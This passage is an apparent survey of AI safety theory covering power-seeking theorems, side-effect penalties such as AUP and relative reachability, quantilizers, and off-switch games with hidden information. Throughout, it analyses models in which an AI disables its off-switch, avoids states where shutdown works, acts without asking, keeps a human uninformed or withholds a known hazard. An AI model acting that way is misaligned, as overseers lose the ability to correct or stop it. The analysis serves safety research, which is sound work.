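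Another of Tarsney's results shows that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. In an example with four possible outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that wants only one of the four outcomes gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. To predict the choice, we need to know which kind of goal is more common. This limit comes from our ignorance of agents' goals, so it would remain even if they could see everything. Tarsney adds that it matters less for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power,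 which would let it bring about almost any outcome it liked.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five objections, most of them unrelated to the MDP assumption. He argues that agents could avoid shutdown without disempowering humanity. Designers choose reward functions with some care, so a count that treats all permutations equally is little evidence about which ones they will choose. Some of the threats might have simple technical fixes, and the agents in the models lack moral understanding or motivation. Thorstad illustrates the problem with the counting argument using a person who can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most permutations of the correct moral values would favour one of the last three, but this gives us no reason to expect a decent person to do any of them.

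The remaining objection is partly about the framework. Thorstad argues that the theorems assume AI systems intelligent enough to overpower humanity, yet model them with simple reinforcement learning, in which rewards attach directly to states and shutdown is often a single state. A more sophisticated agent might weigh reasons for and against shutdown in ways that this model can't represent. Allowing utilities over histories resolves the complaint about rewards on states, but it doesn't show how such an agent would reason.

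Thorstad also proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the counting argument implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If defenders of the theorems accept this, they must also accept that there is an easy way to make agents harmless. They could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all of Dreamland as much the same, but then the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent will do. The second reply seems more plausible for agents that learn general features. The same dilemma would arise if the theorems counted histories instead of states, because it depends on which outcomes the agent treats as different.

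Krakovna and Kramar partly answer the objection about designers by counting only goals that fit the training data. But they draw uniformly from those goals, so the same objection still applies to every state the agent hasn't visited.

### What training selects for

Recent work on training offers a way to replace the uniform draw with something measurable. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The evidence on one such trait, reward-seeking (discussed in a later section), is mixed. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. But in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tested the open model Olmo 3 for an effect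 that Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported and did not find it.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation from evolutionary biology to a small model with a finite set of prompts and answers. Each answer has a fixed trait score s, and a training step multiplies its probability by a factor ω. The step changes the average trait score by exactly Cov(ω, s), the covariance between ω and s.

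Suppose half of an agent's answers include an objection to being shut down. If a training step multiplies the probability of each of these answers by 1.2 and that of each other answer by 0.8, the covariance between objecting and the multiplier is 0.1, and the share of answers with an objection rises from 50% to 60%. This can happen even if the reward doesn't depend on the objection, as long as answers with an objection tend to be better in some other way that the grader rewards.

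This calculation doesn't require recurrent states or a reward for each step, because an "answer" can be a complete history with a single score. It therefore applies to language agents in a way that Krakovna and Kramar's bound doesn't. But it describes only the prompts it averages over. Their theorem concerns new situations, and to cover those we also need to know how far a trait spreads beyond the training prompts.

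Some evidence comes from training aimed at good traits. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios could improve traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility, as well as scores on several alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce this with open models in *Beneficial Trait RL*. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 16 sampled answers to each of 32 prompts per step, or 51,200 answers in total. The model improved on the targeted traits in subject areas left out of training, and on broader alignment tests. It also became more resistant to prompts telling it to adopt a harmful persona. Results on other models were much weaker, which Samyani and Jozdien attribute mainly to the quality of their synthetic data and to newer models having less room to improve.

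The result for GPT-OSS-20B is hard to reconcile with the assumption that training doesn't constrain behaviour in new contexts. If the model's goals in new contexts were drawn uniformly from all the goals that fit its training data, the improvement would not have carried over to new subject areas. The weaker results on other models mean that developers can't count on this transfer. Better scores on alignment tests also don't establish that a model would accept shutdown when it had a strong reason to continue.

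Direct tests of shutdown resistance could help, depending on their design. The theorems are about the share of possible goals that favour resistance, so counting how often one model interferes with a shutdown command during a task doesn't test them directly. A closer test would train many copies of a model with different rewards, keep only those that behave alike on the training tasks, and then offer each a shutdown in an unfamiliar setting. Researchers could also test the histories version directly by varying whether the log ends at shutdown, since that version predicts a strong tendency to resist only when shutdown leaves few possible continuations.

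## Penalties on side effects

A robot carrying a box across a room may break a vase because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. Designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone, so some researchers add a general penalty for reducing or changing what can happen afterwards. Correcting a mistaken reward function later helps only if the agent hasn't already destroyed what people care about.

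Few theorems cover these penalties, so most of the check concerns the properties that make them useful, such as giving a larger penalty for breaking two vases than for breaking one.

### Three penalties

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy achieves, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y. With γ = 1, this is the best chance of ever getting there. Their penalty, relative reachability, compares the current state s with a baseline state s′, usually the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

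d(s; s′) = (1 ÷ |S|) Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The agent's reward at each step is its task reward minus β times this penalty. Suppose a room contains two vases, each either intact or broken, so there are four states. With γ = 1, the penalty is 1/2 for breaking one vase, because two of the four states become unreachable, and 3/4 for breaking both. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, is 1 in either case, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other.

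Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use a set of auxiliary reward functions instead of a list of states to reach. These can be random and need not resemble what the designers want. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest discounted total of auxiliary reward i that the agent can get after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) subtracts

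λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

from the task reward. AUP charges for increases as well as decreases because of shutdown. An agent that is about to be switched off can raise almost every attainable value by disabling the switch, and a penalty on decreases alone wouldn't discourage this.

The third approach, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, is a bonus for staying able to do an unknown later task, where each task i is to reach a particular state. The agent gets credit for a task only if a reference agent that had done nothing so far could complete it too. If the agent would need Nᵢ steps and the reference agent Nᵢ′, the bonus is

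β × D × Σᵢ F(i) E[γ^max(Nᵢ, Nᵢ′)]

where F(i) is the probability of task i, and D is 1 at the end of a run and 1 − γ before that. Without the reference agent, the bonus would encourage interference. In a restaurant with a conveyor belt, for example, the agent would take a dish of sushi off the belt before a customer could eat it, because some future tasks involve the sushi.

### What counts as doing nothing

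Each of the usual baselines has a known fault.

| Baseline | Compares the current state with | Known fault |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state at the start of the run | The agent interferes with changes it didn't cause, such as a customer eating sushi |
| Inaction | The state if the agent had done nothing since the start | The agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects the reward and puts the vase back to break |
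| Stepwise inaction | The state if the agent had done nothing on its last step only | The agent isn't charged for damage that arrives later |

To catch delayed damage, both AUP and the stepwise version of relative reachability can use a model to simulate several further steps of doing nothing after each option. This sometimes fails, as in an example from the 2020 paper where an agent opens its front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. The agent is penalized for the predicted damage when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The paper therefore recommends the inaction baseline and relies on the task reward to prevent the agent from undoing its own work.

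The inaction baseline breaks the MDP assumption even when the agent observes the full state. The baseline state depends on how much time has passed, so the penalty is not a function of the current state and action alone. In a deterministic world, adding the baseline state to the agent's state restores the Markov property. The stepwise baseline doesn't need this change because it depends only on the previous state.

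### Histories as states

If states are action-observation histories, relative reachability penalizes harmless and harmful actions alike. Waiting and stepping aside, for example, produce different histories, and no later history extends both. So after any action other than waiting, the agent can no longer reach any of the states it could have reached if it had waited.

Suppose an agent in a deterministic world acts for four steps and has three actions: wait, walk past the vase and smash the vase. Of the 121 possible histories, 40 begin with waiting. With γ = 1, the penalty on the first step is 40/121, or about 0.33, whether the agent walks past the vase or smashes it. Leaving actions out of the history helps only if the agent's observations are the same as if it had waited.

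The effect on AUP depends on what the auxiliary rewards are assigned to. Suppose each auxiliary reward assigns a random number between 0 and 1 to each of two final states, "vase intact" and "vase broken". Walking past the vase leaves both states reachable, so there is no penalty. Smashing it lowers the best attainable reward from 2/3 to 1/2 on average, so the average penalty before scaling is 1/6. Treating histories as states doesn't change these numbers, as long as the auxiliary rewards still depend only on the final state.

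Now suppose each complete history has its own independent random reward, and eight complete histories are possible after each first action. The penalty for either action is then the gap between the highest of eight random rewards and the highest of eight others. It averages 16/153, or about 0.10, both for walking past the vase and for smashing it, so its size no longer reflects the action's side effects.

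Turner and colleagues found that as few as five random auxiliary rewards prevented side effects in their tests. They took this as evidence that attainable values are correlated across reward functions, so that harming one objective tends to harm many others. Drawing the rewards independently over histories removes this correlation.

The one convergence theorem for AUP shows that, in a finite MDP, an agent using Q-learning, a standard method that updates its estimate of Q after each step, eventually learns the correct Q-values for the penalised reward. The proof first shows that the estimates for each auxiliary reward converge, so the penalty converges, and then the penalised reward does too. Like the convergence proofs mentioned earlier, it requires that the agent keep trying every action in every state. With histories as states, the agent can do this if it restarts many times, so the theorem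 also holds for repeated episodes of fixed length.

It is less clear whether the estimates converge for an agent that sees only part of the state and keeps a limited summary of its history. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) studies such agents when the reward includes an extra term that depends on the policy. AUP's extra term depends instead on other value functions that the agent is still learning, so the paper doesn't settle whether AUP's estimates converge. Even if they do, they may converge to the wrong values. Even in an MDP, the AUP theorem guarantees only that the agent can learn the penalised objective, not that it will behave safely.

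### Interference in a random world

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper on future tasks proves that, in a deterministic world, no policy earns a larger total bonus than doing nothing. An agent with no other task therefore has no incentive to interfere. Because max(N, N′) is at least N′, the bonus for each task, γ^max(N, N′), is at most γ^N′, which the agent would get by doing nothing. The paper states the theorem only for deterministic worlds, and an example in its appendix shows why this restriction is needed.

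In an example without discounting, a person walks into the agent's room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase that a future task needs. The paper's algorithm uses separate random draws for the agent's run and the reference run. If the agent does nothing, the vase survives in both runs with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the agent moves the vase to safety, only the reference run is at risk, so the probability that the vase survives in both rises to 0.9, which gives the agent an incentive to interfere.

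The appendix suggests using the same random draws in both runs. The person then knocks over the vase in both or in neither, and doing nothing earns 0.9, as much as protecting the vase. But it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator, since nobody can observe what the same person would have done if the agent had behaved differently.

The theorem can still hold when states are hidden. If the world is deterministic and the penalty compares both runs from the same true starting state, the inequality holds for each possible starting state and therefore on average. If histories are the states, the theorem is true but uninformative, because the agent loses the whole bonus whenever it deviates from doing nothing. After a deviation, there is no goal history that both agents can reach.

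### Unseen damage and the cost of looking

Partial observability causes two further faults in AUP, because an attainable value depends on what the agent knows as well as on the state of the world.

The simpler fault is that the agent may receive no penalty for damage it can't perceive. Suppose the vase stands behind a curtain, and the agent's auxiliary rewards depend on what it observes. Smashing the vase changes none of the agent's observations, so the penalty falls from 1/6 to 0. Defining the auxiliary rewards on the hidden state helps only if the agent's model predicts that its action will break the vase, so a robot that doesn't know the vase exists still receives no penalty.

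AUP can also penalize an agent for gathering information. Suppose one of two closed boxes holds a prize, each equally likely, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for getting the prize. The agent may open one box later, but it can look inside them only now. Looking raises its attainable value from 0.5 to 1, so AUP penalizes looking even though the world is unchanged.

| Action | Attainable value given what the agent knows | AUP charge before scaling | Charge if the agent could always see the prize |
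|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Look | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Burn both boxes | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

After scaling, the penalty is λ both for looking and for burning both boxes. *Conservative Agency* sets λ to 0.67 by default and gives a reward of 1 for completing the task.

If the agent could look just as well on the next step, waiting would preserve the option, and looking now would incur almost no penalty. The same effect explains why a simple version of AUP fails to stop an agent from disabling its off-switch. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 for each step that the agent stays on, and γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch now has a value of 250, and waiting has a value of 249 because the agent can still disable it on the next step, so the penalty is 1 instead of 250. Simulating several further steps of doing nothing fixes this, because an agent that does nothing is off by the end of the simulation.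 But the agent is then also penalized for looking whenever the chance to look would expire during those steps.

This would seriously handicap an AI agent that works by gathering information. For example, an agent investigating a server failure should read a log before the system deletes it, but AUP might treat reading the log as a large impact.

Averaging over hidden states can also conceal an impact. Suppose a lever is equally likely to open a storeroom, which would raise an attainable value from 0.5 to 1, or to destroy it, which would lower the value to 0. The average after pulling the lever is still 0.5, so AUP charges nothing. An agent that knew what the lever did would pay 0.5 in either case. (AUP has the same problem in an ordinary MDP if a coin toss decides what the lever does.)

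### Possible repairs

One repair is to penalize only decreases in attainable value. Looking then incurs no penalty, because the agent can always ignore what it learned and so its attainable value never falls. But disabling the off-switch also incurs no penalty, which is why AUP penalizes increases too. Relative reachability penalizes only decreases, but when applied to beliefs it can still penalize looking, since an agent that has seen the prize may be unable to return to a state of not knowing.

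Another repair is to work out the charge separately for each hidden state and then average it using the agent's belief b:

Σₛ b(s) |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ is the value for an agent that sees everything. The penalty is 0 for looking into the boxes, 1 for burning them, and 0.5 for pulling the lever. It also applies to smashing a vase behind a curtain if the agent knows the vase is there.

However, this penalty ignores power that comes from knowledge. Suppose an agent reads a file of passwords that it doesn't need. An agent that sees everything would know the passwords already, so the charge is 0. AUP on beliefs would charge for reading the file, which seems right. The file and the boxes have the same structure, because in both cases knowledge raises the attainable value and the world stays as it was. A formula that uses only these values can't tell them apart. Designers could choose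 auxiliary rewards that involve other people's accounts but not prizes in boxes, but they would then have to say what matters, which these penalties were meant to avoid. (A corrigibility proof discussed later uses a belief-based penalty.)

Turner and colleagues speculate that in partially observable environments a few auxiliary rewards related to the task would be enough to make an agent conservative. For instance, an agent that had learned to handle vases and to clean would be penalized for breaking vases and making messes. This could reduce unseen damage if the learned values respond to early signs of it. It wouldn't solve the problem with looking, because information that helps with the task will often also help with related auxiliary rewards.

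Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), recasts the problem as a game in which the human tells the agent its objective only after a delay. The agent maximises its expected performance over the plausible objectives. Looking then helps the agent instead of hurting it. But gathering resources can help too, so the agent's behaviour depends heavily on which objectives count as plausible.

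*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces AUP's attainable values with scores from a group of overseers. It proves a bound on the average loss that holds for any sequence of states, provided someone observes the loss after each action.

| Property | Restated version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability charges more for greater damage | Histories as states | False without the assumption |
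| AUP charges more for smashing a vase than for passing it | Histories as states, auxiliary rewards on underlying states | Carries over |
| | Auxiliary rewards drawn over histories | False without the assumption |
| | Hidden states, auxiliary rewards on observations | False without the assumption |
| Q-learning with AUP converges | Histories as states, repeated episodes of fixed length | Carries over |
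| | Hidden states, limited summary of the history | Not known |
| The future-task bonus gives no incentive to interfere | Random world, separate draws for the two runs | False without the assumption |
| | Hidden states, deterministic world, same true starting state | Carries over |
| | Histories as states | True but uninformative |

All of these properties still hold when only the human has a partial view, because the formulas don't involve the human. The experiments show that this reasoning doesn't extend to choosing the strength of the penalty.

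### What the test agents could see

The early experiments used gridworlds, small grids in which an agent moves one square at a time. In the 2018 tests of relative reachability, the agent received the full state at every step and had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. Relative reachability and an early form of AUP both did well with the stepwise baseline. With the starting-state baseline, the agents took the sushi off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues chose β for each penalty by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best score on the designer's true preferences. Only the experimenters could see this score, so the results depend on an evaluator who notices all the damage.

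The 2019 tests of AUP used five gridworlds, which included a crate that could get stuck in a corner, a person in the way and an off-switch. AUP with simulated steps passed all five. Relative reachability, with the inaction baseline, disabled the off-switch and put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. The agents didn't observe the time step, although episodes ended after 20 steps. This is a mild form of partial observability, since the agents could see the objects they might damage.

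The future-task experiments used the largest β that still let the agent complete its task, so they didn't need an evaluator that could see everything. With exact calculations and a baseline, the agent caused no side effects and didn't interfere. But the exact method ran out of memory in a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. In that puzzle, an agent that used a neural network to approximate the bonus caused an average of 1.04 side effects per run, compared with 3 for an agent without the bonus.

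Turner also reports that AUP worked in SafeLife, a set of much more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, without reducing performance on the intended task. This is better evidence that the method scales than any of the gridworld results.

None of these gridworlds includes damage the agent can't see or information it can observe only for a limited time, so the tests couldn't have revealed either fault. Adding a vase behind a wall and a note that disappears after one step would be an easy way to test for both.

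### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers limit side effects without measuring impact. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over plans, such as the plans a person might choose, and ranks them by expected utility. It then picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution rather than always choosing the highest-scoring plan.

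With q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks from the best tenth, so no plan is more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Let D(a) be the base probability of plan a, and let c(a) be its expected cost, which can't be negative. The quantilizer's expected cost is then at most

Σₐ (D(a) ÷ q) c(a) = (1 ÷ q) × the base distribution's expected cost

The proof uses no states or transitions. The cost may depend on the whole history, and it may include damage that neither the agent nor any person ever sees. The bound therefore holds unchanged for hidden states and history-dependent objectives. It is useful only if the base distribution is fairly safe, since a disaster that happens one time in a thousand under the base distribution could happen one time in a hundred under the quantilizer.

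The bound gets much worse if the agent quantilizes each action separately. Every step can multiply the probability of a history by 1/q, so after T steps the bound is (1/q)^T times the base policy's expected cost. An agent can reach this bound. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, the base policy takes each with probability 0.1, and each has the highest expected utility at its step. The base policy causes the disaster one time in a thousand. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes it every time if it chooses step by step, but at most one time in a hundred if it samples whole plans.

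In a finite MDP, limiting visit counts instead avoids this compounding. If a policy's visit counts are at most K times those of the base policy, any cost that adds up over states is also at most K times as large. This argument requires a state-based cost. Suppose two emails each reveal half of a password, and the state doesn't record which emails the agent has sent. The base policy sends each email in 5% of runs but never sends both in the same run. With K = 10, the limit allows a policy to send both in half of all runs, which raises the chance of revealing the password from 0 to 50%. A quantilizer that samples whole plans would never send both, because the base distribution never does.

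The difference matters for agents built on language models. A common way to improve an answer is to generate several and keep the one with the highest score. Choosing the best of ten complete answers makes any particular answer at most ten times as likely, much like quantilizing with q = 0.1. But an agent acting in the world usually can't try ten complete runs and undo nine of them. If it instead picks the best of ten options at each of 20 steps, the limit on harm rises to 10²⁰ times the base level, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.

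## The off-switch game when human and AI see different things

A side-effect penalty can stop an AI from disabling its off-switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies another reason for an AI to leave the switch working. If the AI wants what the human wants but isn't sure what that is, the human's decision to press the switch is useful information.

### Why an uncertain AI waits

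In the off-switch game, an AI is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the AI has only a probability distribution over it. The AI moves first. It can act immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or wait for the human to either approve the action or switch the AI off. Both players want the outcome that is best for the human.

Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. If the AI waits, a rational human approves the action when U is 10 and presses the switch when U is −20, so waiting is worth 7 on average. In general, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], while the better of acting at once and switching off is worth max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worse, because the human can pick the better outcome for each value of U, whereas the AI must make one choice for all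 of them. Waiting is strictly better whenever U could be either positive or negative.

This theorem doesn't depend on Markov dynamics. The game lasts one round, so it has no transitions or recurrent states, and U can be the value of a whole history. The theorem also relies on a departure from the usual MDP. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent in an MDP can ignore uncertainty about its reward function, because it would act the same way if its reward function were the average of the possible ones. That is true only if the agent can't learn more about the reward. In the off-switch game, the AI can learn more by waiting, so U works like a hidden state.

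The paper notes that the human's decision is the AI's only source of information about U. If the AI had other sources, it might disable the switch, gather information from them and then decide for itself.

The proof also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. The human can pick the better outcome for each value of U only if they know U, which depends on what the action will do as well as on what they want. A footnote in the paper mentions that the two may have different information, but it discusses only the case where the AI lacks a fact the human has.

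### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider humans who choose badly, such as a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off-switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that the AI's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when it is good and when it is bad, and the probability that the human chooses correctly in each case. The AI does better by acting at once than by waiting if it expects to lose more from good actions the human would block than from bad actions the human would stop.

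In the example above, suppose the human makes the right choice with probability r, whether U is 10 or −20. Waiting is then worth 7r − 6(1 − r), which is more than 1 if r is above 54%. If the AI is instead 95% sure that U is 10, waiting is better only if r is above 90%. So a more confident AI needs a more reliable human before it will wait. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that the AI in Wängberg and colleagues' model never learns the human's preferences.

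A perfectly rational human can also choose badly for lack of information, and this affects the AI's choice in the same way.

### The file-deletion game

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the premise that the human knows everything the AI knows. The value of the action now depends on a state, and the human and the AI each receive their own observation of it. They still share a payoff, know the rules and reason perfectly.

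In the paper's main example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
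| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a computer that runs version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete the files.

If the assistant always waits, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. With version 1.0, approving yields an average payoff of (3 − 5) ÷ 2 = −1, so the user refuses. With version 2.0, it yields (−1 + 5) ÷ 2 = 2, so the user approves. The expected payoff across both versions is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

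Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits when the code is modern. The user's best replies are still to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. An AI can therefore share the human's goal, face a perfectly rational human and still do better by not waiting.

This happens because the user would misjudge legacy code on both versions, refusing it on version 1.0, where it works, and approving it on version 2.0, where it fails. With legacy code, waiting is worth −1/2 on average, and running it is worth 1.

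### When full deference is still optimal

Garber and colleagues' Proposition 4.3 gives a condition under which the AI can always wait. Call the AI's observation redundant if, for anyone who already knows the human's observation, it adds no information about the state. If the AI's observation is redundant, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI always waits. The human doesn't have to see the whole state or know exactly what the AI saw. (The paper writes this condition as a Markov chain from the state to the human's observation to the AI's, but it has nothing to do with transitions over time.)

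To prove this, we can compare the real AI with a better-informed one that sees exactly what the human sees. The human could make any choice the better-informed AI could, and make it just as well, so always waiting is optimal for that pair. The real AI has at most a noisy copy of the human's observation, so it can't help the human get a higher payoff than the better-informed AI could. It reaches the same payoff by always waiting, so always waiting is optimal for it too.

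In the original game, the AI observes nothing about U, so its observation is trivially redundant. The AI's observation is not redundant in the file-deletion game, because the user can't work out the type of code from the version number.

In the reverse case, where the human's observation is redundant, there is an optimal pair in which the AI never waits. When the human and the AI see the same thing, both conclusions hold, so the shared payoff gives the AI no reason to prefer waiting to acting. Proposition 4.3 is therefore weaker than the original theorem, which gives an uncertain AI a strict reason to wait.

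If the AI can send the human its entire observation, there is also at least one optimal pair of policies in which the AI always waits for the human's decision. This condition is difficult to meet for a coding agent that has read forty files and whose reviewer reads one paragraph, because that paragraph must contain everything the agent learned that matters for the decision.

A theorem in *Human Control* (2023) instead assumes that the AI knows what the human has observed. This is one of four conditions that together ensure an AI that learns the human's goal shuts down when it should. The file-deletion assistant fails this condition as well, since it doesn't know the version number.

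| Restated version of the off-switch theorem | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Objective over whole histories, human knows its value | Carries over |
| Hidden states, AI's observation redundant | Carries over, though always waiting may tie with other policies |
| Hidden states, AI has private information | False without the assumption |
| Hidden states, AI can send its whole observation | Carries over, with the same possible tie |

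### More information can mean less deference

Garber and colleagues show that an AI should not always wait more often as the human learns more or as the AI learns less, although these results suggest that it should.

The example for Proposition 4.9 adds a version 1.1 to the file-deletion game. The code is now either type A, compatible with 1.0 and 2.0, or type B, compatible with 1.1 and 2.0. All six combinations of version and code type are equally likely.

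| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the user sees only the first digit of the version number. On version 1.x, running either type of code has a negative average payoff, so the user refuses whenever the assistant asks. On version 2.0 the user approves. The assistant's best reply is always to wait, and the expected payoff is (3 + 3) ÷ 6 = 1.

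Now the user sees the full version number. The user should approve on version 1.1, to gain the 3 from type B, and still refuse on version 1.0, to avoid the −5. But this policy is wrong for type A on both versions, because it blocks a gain of 1 and approves a loss of 2. If the assistant always waited, the expected payoff would be (−2 + 3 + 3 + 3) ÷ 6 = 7/6. If it runs type A without asking, the payoff is (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3) ÷ 6 = 4/3, which is the best possible. The extra digit makes both players better off, and the assistant waits less.

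Proposition 4.11 shows that giving the AI less information can also make it wait for the human less often. In its example, an assistant can try to fix all the bugs in a program, which helps novice programmers but may introduce new bugs into an expert's code. An assistant that can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs waits unless there are many. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it waits only when there are few, because the gain from helping an expert with many bugs outweighs the loss from helping one with some.

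Surprisingly, letting the AI send the human one more message can make it wait less (Proposition 5.7). In the proposition's example, only the AI can tell three kinds of situation apart. With no messages, the AI always waits. With two possible messages, it uses them to distinguish the two situations that the human most needs to tell apart, and acts alone in the third. The printed example has a tie, because an AI that always waits can earn just as much by using the same message for two of the situations. Raising one of the payoffs by half breaks the tie, so the proposition is still true.

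Proposition 5.8 shows that taking a message away from the human can also make the AI wait less. Without the message, the AI switches itself off in situations where it would otherwise have acted or waited. It isn't evading the human in this case, so waiting less doesn't always mean resisting shutdown more.

One might suspect that all this comes from the AI using its decision to wait as a signal. Garber and colleagues test this by assuming that the human ignores the fact that the AI has asked and relies only on their own observation. The results about information in Propositions 4.9 and 4.11 still hold. The expected payoff can now also fall when the human learns more, which could give an AI a reason to keep the human uninformed. (A later section covers AIs that tamper with what the human observes.)

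### Extensions with and without Markov dynamics

Several papers extend the off-switch game, and two of them bring Markov transitions back in.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studies what happens when the AI is wrong about the human's goal without suspecting it. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns a person's goal while pursuing it. The game has several steps with Markov transitions, and both players see the state, but the AI doesn't see a parameter of the human's reward. In 10% of cases, the AI's reward function also contains a sign error. Half of these cases, or 5% of all runs, end in a loss of 50 whatever the human says. These losses lower the average payoff by 2.5, and no run can earn more than 2, so the human loses on average. Adding an off-switch doesn't help, because the faulty AI has no incentive to obey it.

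If the designers hard-code the AI to obey a shutdown order, the human can earn 0.9 on average. But if the AI can avoid the states in which the button works, it will, and the game becomes a losing one again. Better observation wouldn't solve this problem, since both players already see the state of the world. The AI draws the wrong conclusion about the human's goal from the human's decision.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses a Markov game, which is an MDP with more than one player. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act alone or ask, and at the same time the human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The human can intervene only if the AI asks. The game has finitely many states, both players see the current state, and both use stationary policies.

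By the main theorem, if the AI gains by switching from asking to acting in some state, the human doesn't lose. The theorem assumes that a single function, called a potential, changes by exactly as much as either player's value when that player changes policy. It also assumes that the human doesn't benefit from merely being asked more often. If the AI gains from the switch, the potential rises, and the human's value rises by at least as much.

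When both players have the same reward, the theorem follows immediately because their values are always equal, with or without hidden states. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the AI will ask. In the file-deletion game, for example, the shared payoff rises from 1 to 7/4 when the assistant stops asking about legacy code.

Overman and Bayati also tested the approach on 144 scenarios in which an AI uses tools such as email and payment services. Two language models, one playing the AI and one the human, learned to coordinate on risky steps, which reduced safety violations. By design, asking and overseeing together always led to a safe next step in these scenarios. The tests therefore don't cover a human who approves a harmful action because they can't see the danger.

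*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) adds a second AI and keeps the game to one round. In one version, an AI defends a computer network against an attacker and can ask a human which move to make. An uncertain defender has a reason to ask a rational human who shares its goal, but it never gains by asking a human who chooses at random. In another version, two AIs are unsure whether their interests conflict, and in some cases they seek supervision more as the human becomes less rational. The human still knows which game the players are in, so both versions keep the premise that Garber and colleagues drop.

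Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives both sides private information and penalizes asking. In the main example, a warehouse robot wants to grab an item from a high shelf, and its sensors show that the shelf will collapse. The operator can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. The grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so the operator expects a payoff of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve. The robot knows that asking would carry a penalty of 100 and change nothing, so it doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses.

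If the robot asked only when it had detected a hazard, and the operator knew this, the question would be a warning and the operator would refuse. In this example, private information makes the robot fail to report a danger it knows about, even though it shares the operator's goal. Tong leaves out Markov transitions to get exact results for one round, and names the POMDP version as the main open problem.

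| Model | What is hidden, and from whom | Markov transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | The human's preferences, from the AI | No |
| Wängberg and colleagues | The same, and whether the human will choose well | No |
| Carey | A reward parameter, from the AI, which may also have a faulty reward function | Yes |
| Garber and colleagues | Parts of the state, from each player | No |
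| Dable-Heath and colleagues | Which game they are playing, from the AIs | No |
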